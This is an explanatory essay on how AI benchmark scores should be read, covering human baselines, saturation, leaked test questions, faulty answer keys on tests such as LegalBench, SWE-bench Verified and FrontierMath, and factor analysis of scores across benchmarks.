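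This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may be better if it covers more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved as they got longer. But according to the model, the excellent document would win only 57% of the time if length were balanced, slightly more than the 54.2% for rubrics in the main experiment. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The large advantage for preferences is therefore less certain than the headline figures suggest.

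All eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order more often when choosing between documents than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it 89.0% of the time when choosing and 46.5% with rubrics. But a grader that simply favoured long documents would have done even better, so these results are weak evidence that AI graders can recognise good legal work. The documents also came from a single model whose instructions raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real drafts more often have a mix of strengths and weaknesses, such as being thorough but imprecise.

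Even if preferences rank documents better, they give less information about each one. A rubric can show that a memo left out a filing deadline, which helps the lawyer correct the memo and the developer improve the model. A preference shows only which of two documents is better, and one will win even if neither is fit to send to a client.

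## What the human baseline stands for

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks as a model, and it makes the model's score easier to judge. But "human level" can mean the level of the average person, a typical professional, a majority vote or the winner of a contest. Suppose five people each answer 81% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right about 95% of the time, and at least one of them is right almost every time. A model that scores 90% would therefore be above the group's average but below its majority vote.

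The four benchmarks have very different baselines.

| Benchmark | People in the comparison | What the human figure is |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 61 people with professional experience in machine learning | Average score after about eight hours |
| LegalBench | None | None |
| CulturalBench | People from the places the questions are about | Share of answers that match the key (92.4%) |
| Cybench | Teams in public contests | Time the fastest team took on each task |

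### The same questions under different conditions

Human scores also depend heavily on how testers run the test. The clearest evidence comes from benchmarks of questions about pictures. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer 960 questions from ten such benchmarks. In the main experiment, they cut each question to two answer options, then varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question first.

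| Time with the picture | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image before getting the question, but only six beat those who knew the question and could take their time. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so a claim of "superhuman" vision could depend on how the people were tested, which few benchmark papers mention.

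The answer format mattered even more. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options for 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. Some of that drop occurred because blind guessing gets about 25% with the restored options instead of 50%.

One benchmark in the set, V\*, asks about small details in large pictures. Its builders reported a human score of 98.95%, but in Kang and colleagues' best condition people scored only 60.6%, not far above chance. The two figures come from different samples of questions and different formats, but the likeliest reason for the gap is that Kang and colleagues showed every picture at a fixed size, which made some details too small to see. V\* and two similar benchmarks supplied 30% of all the questions, but 76% of those that the stronger models got right and the human majority got wrong. On such questions, a model's advantage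 may come more from how the pictures were displayed to people than from greater ability.

### The 92.4% on CulturalBench

Chiu and colleagues give one human score for CulturalBench, although models score very differently in its two formats. o1 was three points behind people on the Easy version and 31 behind on the Hard one. Which gap is fair depends on how people answered. Someone who picks "chopsticks and spoons" from a list implies a verdict on all four utensils, but doesn't have to decide about spoons separately, as the Hard version requires. If people answered that way, only the three-point gap compares them with o1 on the same task.

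There is also a risk of circularity. If the local checkers, at least four of whom had to agree on each answer, also supplied the baseline, every question with a single correct answer has a human score of either 80% or 100%. The average then can't fall below 80%, however much the wider population disagrees. A score of 92.4% would then mean that the checkers were unanimous on a share $u$ of the questions, where

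$$0.8(1-u) + u = 0.924, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 0.62.$$

A more useful figure would be the score of a sixth person from the same place who had no part in choosing the questions. If 60% of a population would give a particular answer and that answer passes the filter, the five checkers average 85% on it, but the sixth person still has only a 60% chance of agreeing with them.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for newcomers. If a share $p$ of the population would give the accepted answer, then among questions that pass the filter the checkers are unanimous on

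$$\frac{p^5}{5p^4(1-p)+p^5} = \frac{p}{5-4p}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.62 gives $p = 0.89$, so newcomers would score about 89% if all the questions were equally contested. Some questions are surely more contested than others, so newcomers would score less. For example, if everyone agreed on half of the questions and the other half were equally contested, newcomers would average about 81%. Giving the finished questions to people who had never seen them would be a cheap way to check the true figure.

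The 80% floor doesn't hold for questions with several correct answers if four of five people have to agree on each option separately. Four people could each dissent on a different option, and only one would get the whole question right. People did only slightly worse on these questions, so such cases must be rare.

In another respect, the baseline sets a very high bar for models, because each person presumably answered for one place while a model answers for all 45. Someone who scored 92.4% on their own country and guessed blindly about the other 44 would average about 26% on the Easy version, assuming equal numbers of questions. No individual has the knowledge that 92.4% represents. The baseline is the right comparison for a traveller choosing whether to ask a model or a local, but it can't settle whether a model knows more about the world's customs than a person does.

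### The fastest of thousands of teams

Cybench has no human success rate, only first solve times, which record how long the first team took to solve each puzzle. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because earlier puzzle collections rated difficulty by the points that organisers assigned before anyone played. First solve times reflect how competitors performed, and competitors have a reason to hurry because the first team to solve a puzzle can earn extra points or prizes. The times also ranked the puzzles well by how difficult they were for 2024 models.

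As a measure of how long the work takes people, it is much weaker. Let $F(t)$ be the share of teams that would solve a puzzle within time $t$. If $n$ teams try it independently, the chance that at least one has solved it by then is

$$1-(1-F(t))^n,$$

which reaches 50% when $F(t)$ is only about $0.69/n$. SekaiCTF had 981 teams, so a typical first solve time there is one that about one team in 1,400 could match. Hack The Box had 4,493 teams, which makes it one in 6,500. (Not every team tries every puzzle, so the real odds are less extreme.) The same puzzle would therefore tend to get a shorter time in the bigger contest, and look easier, without any change in the puzzle.

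Other features of the measure make some puzzles look harder than they are. Hack The Box didn't publish first solve times, so Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every puzzle and used the earliest time among them for each one, though another team may have been faster. They also counted from the start of the contest, so the totals include any time a team spent on other puzzles first. For SekaiCTF, which released its puzzles in waves, they could count from each puzzle's release.

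A time of two hours could represent 20 minutes of work by one person who spent the rest of the time on something else, or two full hours of work by each of six people. The contest clock records both as two hours, though the second took 36 times as much effort. An employer would need the person-hours to know how much labour a model saves.

Comparisons with other collections have a similar problem. InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school puzzles, took its own builders an average of 3.5 minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues cite this figure to show that Cybench is harder. It is, but the comparison probably understates the difference, because that average is for a few researchers, while Cybench's times are from contest winners.

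The closest thing to a human success rate is those eight teams, fewer than 0.2% of the field at Hack The Box. A model that solves all 17 Cybench tasks from that contest has done what at least those eight teams did. More teams may have solved the same 17, since Cybench leaves out some of the contest's challenges.

### A stranger's first day

RE-Bench has the best-documented baseline of the four, but the experts METR recruited were new to the problem. An engineer who has worked on a training script for a year knows which parts are slow, which fixes failed last month and why an odd-looking setting is there. A newcomer has to find this out first. If that takes two of the eight hours, someone who already knows the code has a third more time to improve it. The model is also new to the code, but it can read a whole program in minutes, so a short time limit probably favours it. This advantage is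 modest in RE-Bench because its programs are small. It could be much larger in a company's main codebase, where the relevant comparison is with a colleague who already knows the code.

LegalBench has no human score, which makes the top models' scores hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 gets 88.56%. If practising lawyers would match the answer key 99% of the time, the model makes about 11 times as many mistakes as they do. If they would match it 88% of the time, the model is as good as they are on these questions, and many of its "mistakes" may be matters on which lawyers differ. We can't use the answer key to tell which is true, because the person who wrote it would score 100% by definition. Guha and colleagues guess how law students would do on one task, but that isn't a baseline for all 162 tasks.

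A human baseline for LegalBench would also require choosing which lawyers to test. Contract specialists would do well on the many contract tasks and perhaps poorly on hearsay. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam fell sharply when Martínez changed the comparison group, which suggests how much that choice matters.

### Standards for baselines

Missing and vague baselines are common. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 picture-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not how many people were tested. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for its human participants. Kang and colleagues say these are gaps in documentation and don't show that the studies were careless, but readers still can't tell which studies to trust.

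Researchers disagree most about which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can imply a single standard level of human ability. For instance, a sample that includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline sets a lower bar than one of healthy, educated adults. The paper treats human data as a way to fix a scale, like choosing Celsius for temperature. Researchers can then place both AI systems and different groups of people on that scale.

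That is a sensible way to compare systems with one another, and it avoids arguments about who counts as a normal human. For an expert-level test, however, readers mainly want to know which group was chosen. A representative sample of adults would solve very few of Cybench's puzzles, so a model that beat them might still be useless to a security team.

The most concrete reporting standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, but they expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. A report with a human baseline should say

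- who the people were and how the testers recruited them;
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the testers got them to perform, including the time, resources and incentives they had.

A benchmark report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. LegalBench could reasonably cite cost, since few lawyers will answer tens of thousands of questions. But having lawyers answer a few hundred would greatly narrow the range of possible human scores.

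McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise, a point they credit to Wei and colleagues, whose 2025 paper argues for rigorous and transparent human baselines. Reporting was uneven when STREAM appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with STREAM and found noticeable differences, with example questions and testing conditions among the weaker areas. STREAM judges only the reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a poor baseline, such as one set by three inexperienced people, as long as it described that baseline in full.

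### From beating experts to replacing them

People often go from a baseline straight to a conclusion about jobs. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The model did better than experts on the test.
2. The experts' result shows how well professionals do with their usual time, tools and knowledge.
3. The tasks on the test make up the job.
4. An employer has to choose between the expert and the model.
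5. So the model can replace the expert.

LegalBench can't show that a model did better than experts, because no experts took the test. Cybench can't either, because a model's success rate and a human team's first solve time measure different things. If the first team to solve a puzzle took 11 minutes, a model that also solves it may have been slower or faster. The comparison is possible on CulturalBench. If the filter did inflate the human score, a model that beat 92.4% would deserve more credit, and one that fell a few points short might still match a newcomer.

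RE-Bench supports the claim that models beat experts. Its baseline can't show how professionals perform with their usual knowledge, because the experts were given problems from outside their own work. The picture tests had a similar weakness, because people had to use a small image when they would normally lean in or zoom.

Even the best human baseline cannot show that the tasks make up the job. If METR recruited the best engineers in the world and paid them very well, their scores would still measure only how well they could improve a program on a stated metric.

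Even equal scores can hide different abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns against assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful test of a fluent language model, because people readily project human traits onto machines. One practical check is to see whether the model and the people fail on the same questions. If their accuracies are $a$ and $h$ and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on a share

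$$a(1-h) + h(1-a)$$

of the questions. For two test-takers who each score 90%, that is 18%. An employer who swapped one for the other would see the same number of mistakes, but mostly in new places, where existing checks might not catch them.

In practice the mistakes overlap somewhat. SigLIP is a model that processes the picture separately from the question. Given its accuracy, if its mistakes were unrelated to people's, it would have disagreed with the majority of people who only glimpsed the picture on about 430 of Kang and colleagues' 960 questions. It disagreed on about 370, which still leaves many questions on which one side could have corrected the other.

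An employer may not have to choose between the expert and the model. If two test-takers each score 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one is right 99% of the time, so a pair who could tell whose answer to trust would do far better than either alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, criticise the field for concentrating on superhuman performance by AI systems working alone. A baseline of unaided experts suits that kind of evaluation, but it doesn't measure what an expert would achieve with the model's help.

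A person and a model working together won't necessarily do better either. A person who can't judge the model's advice may add little to it, as with the novices in RAND's chatbot trial.

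## Saturation, leaked questions and wrong answer keys

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to tell from chance and their scores are near the highest the test allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

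They measure how tightly the top models cluster with the index

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. $S$ is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap outgrows the error. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high.

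$S$ depends heavily on how one estimates the error. On LegalBench in October 2026, the best score was 88.56% and the fifth-best was 87.40%. If its roughly 91,000 questions count as independent, the standard error is about 0.15 points and $S$ is practically zero. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of the number of questions, here about 300, which gives an $S$ of about 0.82. The higher figure is more useful for LegalBench, because a one-point lead that is statistically significant with one prompt could easily disappear with another.

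### Mastery, leaks and faulty keys

A high score may mean that models have mastered the skill, in which case saturation is good news. It may also result from contamination, which means that the questions and answers were in the training data. Errors in the answer key lower scores by marking correct answers wrong, so scores level off below 100% however much models improve.

These causes can act together, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a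 correct fix that used another name failed.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score about 84%, not far above the best model's score. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned the software version that introduced an unstated requirement. Leaks were raising the score while faulty tests lowered it, so a score near 80% was a poor measure of programming ability.

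OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had reached 80.3%, although a model that failed every broken task could score only about 70%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed. Others left out requirements that models may have guessed or remembered.

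### LegalBench's plateau

LegalBench is a harder case. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 82.21%, only about six points below the best model of October 2026. Some newer models also score lower than older ones. For example, GPT-5.2 scores 82.76%, while GPT-5 scores 86.02%. A general lack of progress in law is an unlikely explanation, because models improved a great deal on Harvey's longer legal tasks during 2026.

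| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models have mastered the skill | They do just as well on new questions of the same kind | Lawyers write new questions |
| The questions have leaked | Models do worse on new questions, and repeat the key's mistakes | The same new questions, plus old ones with known errors |
| The key is wrong or arguable | Strong models from different developers give the same "wrong" answer, and lawyers agree with them | Lawyers answer those questions without seeing the key |
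| Models still make real mistakes | Lawyers agree with the key | The same regrading by lawyers |

A leak is the weakest explanation for a plateau at this level, because a model that had memorised the answer key and used it would score close to 100%, and none does. Partial memorisation could still have added a few points to many models' scores.

Mastery can't explain the plateau alone either, since it too predicts a score near 100%. It becomes plausible in combination with a faulty key. Suppose the key is wrong on a share $e$ of yes-or-no questions, and a model answers correctly with probability $a$ whether or not the key is right. Its score is

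$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e,$$

because on a question with a wrong key the model gets credit only for a mistake. The next table works backwards from the published scores to each model's true error rate.

| Share of wrong keys | GPT-4o's true error rate | Claude Fable 5's true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 1.8% |

If the answer key is perfect, two years of progress removed about a third of the errors. If one answer in ten in the key were wrong, the same six-point gain would mean that errors had fallen to less than a fifth of their earlier rate and that the best model had nearly mastered the valid questions. This calculation is rough because not every LegalBench task has yes-or-no answers, but it shows why scores that level off near an unknown maximum are hard to interpret.

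An error rate of 10% would be high for a benchmark whose organisers checked each submission for legal correctness, though harder tests have had higher error rates. Some LegalBench answer keys are also arguable rather than plainly wrong. One question asks about "notice requirements" in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and Vals AI marked a model's answer wrong because it named Rule 5 instead of Rule 4. The answer also mentioned that Rule 4 covers serving a summons and complaint, so the model described the right rule correctly but answered as if the question were about notice during a lawsuit. A lawyer with a case already under way might read the question the same way. Vals AI warns that this single question does not represent the whole benchmark.

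Arguable answer keys could also explain why some newer models score lower, since a model that finds an exception may reject the simple answer in the key. But the settings probably matter too. DeepSeek V3.2 scores 76.08% when it reasons before answering and 65.96% when it doesn't, while reasoning lowers Claude Sonnet 4's score by about a point. DeepSeek R1, a model built for reasoning, scores 67.32%, compared with 80.76% for the simpler DeepSeek V3. That gap looks more like a problem with answer format than a lack of legal knowledge.

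### Regrading the questions that strong models miss

The most informative check would start with the questions that strong models from different developers all get wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 would all miss only about three questions in 91,000. A much larger number would suggest a shared cause, such as a wrong answer key or a point of law that all five models get wrong.

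Lawyers could then answer those questions without seeing the key or the models' answers, with ordinary questions mixed in so that they don't expect a trick every time. If they mostly agree with the key, the models share a weakness. If they mostly agree with the models, the key is wrong. If the lawyers split, the question has no single correct answer and should not count. The lawyers should also check some questions where the models' answers matched the key, because a model that makes the same mistake as the key gets credit for it.

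Statistics can help reviewers choose which questions to check. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions with unusual patterns of answers across many models. Models with high overall scores should answer a sound question correctly more often than models with low scores, so a question is suspicious if the weaker models do better on it. The researchers flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks for experts to review. In the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged questions.

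Some of the faults were in the grading program rather than the answer key. On a GSM8K problem about the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid as graded, nearly all because of the grading program. Such faults can change rankings a great deal. After an earlier revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

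Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations. Vals AI's LegalBench table has 151 entries, so it should have enough data. But their method can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, because results that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Lawyers would have to find any errors in those questions by regrading them.

### How questions leak

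*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which training can spoil a test. In direct contamination, the training data contains the questions and their answers. In derivative contamination, it contains only the source material, such as the contract behind a question. In temporal contamination, a model asked to predict an event has trained on text written after it. In distributional contamination, the question is new but follows a pattern so familiar from training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

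Direct contamination is plausible for LegalBench and Cybench. LegalBench publishes its tasks as pairs of inputs and outputs, so a program collecting training data can pick up both. Players in hacking contests often post write-ups explaining how they solved each puzzle. One task in Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, is called "GlacierCTF 2023: SOP", which is enough to search for a write-up. A model trained on a write-up may be able to reproduce the method even if it can't reproduce the flag.

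RE-Bench has no single answer to memorise, though a published solution could give a model the idea that makes a program fast. On CulturalBench, it is hardly a fault if a model has already read the facts behind the questions, because knowing facts such as that people in China use spoons is what the benchmark is meant to test. A model that has read the question and its answer key has not shown that it has this knowledge.

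All this shows only that models had the opportunity to memorise answers. Recent models have perfect scores on Cybench, but progress on AISI's separate puzzles suggests that leaks are not the main cause of those scores.

A leak can happen without intent to cheat. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit it. Scores then rise faster than the underlying ability, even if no question enters the training data.

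### Detecting and preventing leaks

Searching the training data for a benchmark's text can reveal leaked questions, but most developers of leading models don't release their data, and the search misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes another method, which needs only the model and uses the order of the questions in a published file. That order is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the published order and to 99 random ones. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a one in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. The test works only if the model was trained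 on the questions in that order, so it misses reworded questions and questions that leaked one at a time.

Testers can also rewrite the questions or compare a model's results on old and new ones, and *Test of Time* (2025) describes both approaches. If a model does much worse when a contract clause has new names and wording but the same meaning, it was probably relying on memory. However, rewriting can accidentally make a question harder, and a model that remembers the idea behind an answer may still answer correctly.

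Testers can make a comparison over time by using questions published before and after the model's training data ends. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied its own measure of contamination to benchmarks with yearly editions. In six models, the median contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after training. For Cybench, a tester could do the same with puzzles from this year's contests, but would need to check that the new puzzles were no harder than the old ones.

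A test that finds no sign of leaked questions is weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which made the leak harder to detect. Several detectors then scored between about 47% and 55%, where 50% is chance, although another kind of detector still scored 88% after a short period of extra training.

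Preventing leaks is therefore better than detecting them, and the usual method is to keep the questions private. This makes a high score easier to believe, but it doesn't keep a benchmark from saturating, because models that master a skill will also saturate a private test of it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, too few to settle the matter.

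### Openness and gaming

*There is no free benchmark*, by Guha and colleagues (*PNAS*, July 2026), describes the trade-off between publishing a benchmark and keeping it secret. When a benchmark is public, outsiders can find its errors, improve it and judge whether its questions resemble real work. But developers may also train on it, deliberately or not. An organisation that publishes its questions can't safely reuse them and has to pay for new ones, which is especially expensive in law. Publication rules typically require academics to put the whole benchmark online.

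A dispute over a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters shows the value of publishing test questions. Academic researchers found that the tool made things up in 33% of their queries. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but only the academics published theirs, so nobody outside the company can check.

Paxton AI advertised a score of 94% on a dataset that word-counting programs nearly solve. This shows that a company can mislead buyers by choosing an easy test, even if it never trains on the test questions. Because the dataset was public, critics could point out how easy it was. The claim would have been much harder to challenge if Paxton had used a secret test of its own.

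One compromise is for an independent body to keep the questions and test everyone's products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated face recognition this way, on private data, since 1994. Guha and colleagues think a well-funded institution could do the same for law. However, outsiders would have to trust the institution to find its own mistakes.

### FrontierMath's rise and its faulty problems

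FrontierMath, a private benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a very hard test can saturate. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Digital Applied (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% in June 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41 private problems, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

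A leak was a reasonable suspicion, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 at the time, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak should have led to a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see.

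The errors in FrontierMath turned out to be a much larger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a major revision in June addressed errors in 42% of problems across all levels. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If correct work on those 19 had earned no credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% of the sound problems.

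Part of the jump from 38% to 88% therefore came from repairing the test. Progress was still very fast, with models going from solving under 10% of the sound problems to nearly all of them in 14 months. The errors probably lasted longer because the problems were secret, so outside mathematicians could not check them. AI models eventually helped find the errors in a review that had flagged fatal ones in about a third of the problems by May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

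Epoch AI's next test avoids both leaks and faulty answer keys. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, so there was no solution to memorise. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so no answer key is needed. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none.

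Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives those scores an index of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation even though the scores are very low. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their index can be high when all models do badly. To tell whether models have mastered a skill, a reader has to look at the scores as well as the gaps between them.

The protection against leaks is also temporary. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. No model tested by late October had training data recent enough to include those solutions, but later models will. Law has no equivalent of Lean, so a legal benchmark built from unsettled questions would still need lawyers to judge the answers.

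### Uses for a saturated test

A test that can't rank the best models may still separate weaker ones. Among small models on LegalBench, Llama 2 7B scores 51.87%, Qwen 2.5 7B scores 69.56% and GPT-5.4 Nano scores 77.92%. A few points of error in the answer key hardly matter when the gaps are that wide. A law firm that wants to sort contract clauses on its own computers could use such scores to shortlist models, then test them on its own contracts.

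Saturated tests can also show when a cheaper model is good enough. GLM Legal scores 86.23% on LegalBench, about two points below Claude Fable 5, and its listed input price is less than a hundredth of Fable's. For work that closely resembles LegalBench's short questions, the more expensive model may not be worth the extra money.

Developers can use an old test to check whether a new version of a model has lost abilities. Leaked questions do less harm here because they will usually have raised both versions' scores, so a sharp fall still needs an explanation. GPT-5 Nano scores 50.13% on LegalBench, 11 points below the older GPT-4.1 Nano and close to what guessing would earn on a yes-or-no question. Someone reading its answers could soon tell whether it gets the law wrong or just writes them in a form the grading program can't read.

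## Whether narrow scores predict broad performance

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. This is the best defence of narrow tests. If one general ability explains most scores, a test of contract clauses also gives some evidence of how well a model writes code, and the test's narrow coverage of its field matters less. A general ability would also support the weakest premise in the argument that high exam scores show competence, which is that a model with the tested skill also has the skills that usually accompany it in people.

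In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in schoolchildren. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that every subject draws on a general intelligence. Researchers now apply factor analysis, which grew out of this work, to language models.

### One ability behind many scores

Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores.

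| Model | Coding | Law | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 57 | 49 |
| B | 35 | 71 | 50 |
| C | 44 | 70 | 66 |
| D | 59 | 69 | 62 |
| E | 80 | 83 | 73 |

The columns mostly rise together. The correlation is 0.822 between coding and law, 0.877 between coding and culture, and 0.785 between law and culture. A one-factor model explains this by giving each model a single ability:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j a_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

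Here $a_i$ is the ability of model $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise, which includes any skill that only test $j$ requires. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the shared ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the noise on different tests is unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are then enough to find each loading. For coding,

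$$\lambda_{\text{coding}}^2 = \frac{0.822 \times 0.877}{0.785} \approx 0.92.$$

The squared loading is the share of the variation in coding scores that the common ability explains. The same calculation gives 74% for law and 84% for culture, so one factor explains about 83% of the variation in the table. With only three tests, almost any set of strong positive correlations will fit a one-factor model, so we would need more tests to find out whether one factor is enough.

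Real models rarely all take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this with a method that places models and benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that have no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests, much as chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

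Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are probably a little higher than they would be for new scores, because the researchers calculated them from the same scores they used to fit the curve.

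As a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability score predicts METR's time horizons, which played no part in the fit. Time horizons measure how long people take on the tasks that a model can complete. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Only 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than a constant guess.

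A composite of many narrow tests usually predicts better than any one of them. That makes sense because a faulty answer key or an odd prompt affects one test and partly averages out over many. But METR's time horizons also come from well-defined tasks, including RE-Bench, so this result still only shows that benchmarks can predict another benchmark.

The exceptions suggest that one number is not quite enough to predict a model's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two components explain most of the variation in nearly the same data. The first is close to general capability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because Claude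 models often combine strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

### Size, date and effort

The common factor in benchmark scores could arise because newer models are usually larger and better trained than older ones, which would make their scores on two skills rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among primary-school children because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it predicts almost nothing within a single class.

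In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied ordinary factor analysis to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores, including many subtasks of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The analysis produced one dominant factor, which seemed to be mainly a stand-in for model size. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't account for size because it was designed for people, who don't differ in scale the way models do.

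Kearns's alternative puts size in explicitly. With a single ability, for simplicity, it has roughly this form:

$$a_i = \gamma \log(\text{size}_i) + u_i, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j a_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

A model's size affects its ability, which in turn affects its scores. The term $u_i$ is the part of a model's ability that its size doesn't explain, such as the benefit of better training data. When Kearns fitted a version with several abilities, the dominant factor disappeared. After accounting for complexity, this version also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error.

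This is good evidence that a large first factor doesn't prove that models have a general intelligence, but it doesn't show that size explains everything. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year if computing power stayed fixed, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Kearns's correction is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because developers mostly keep the models' sizes secret.

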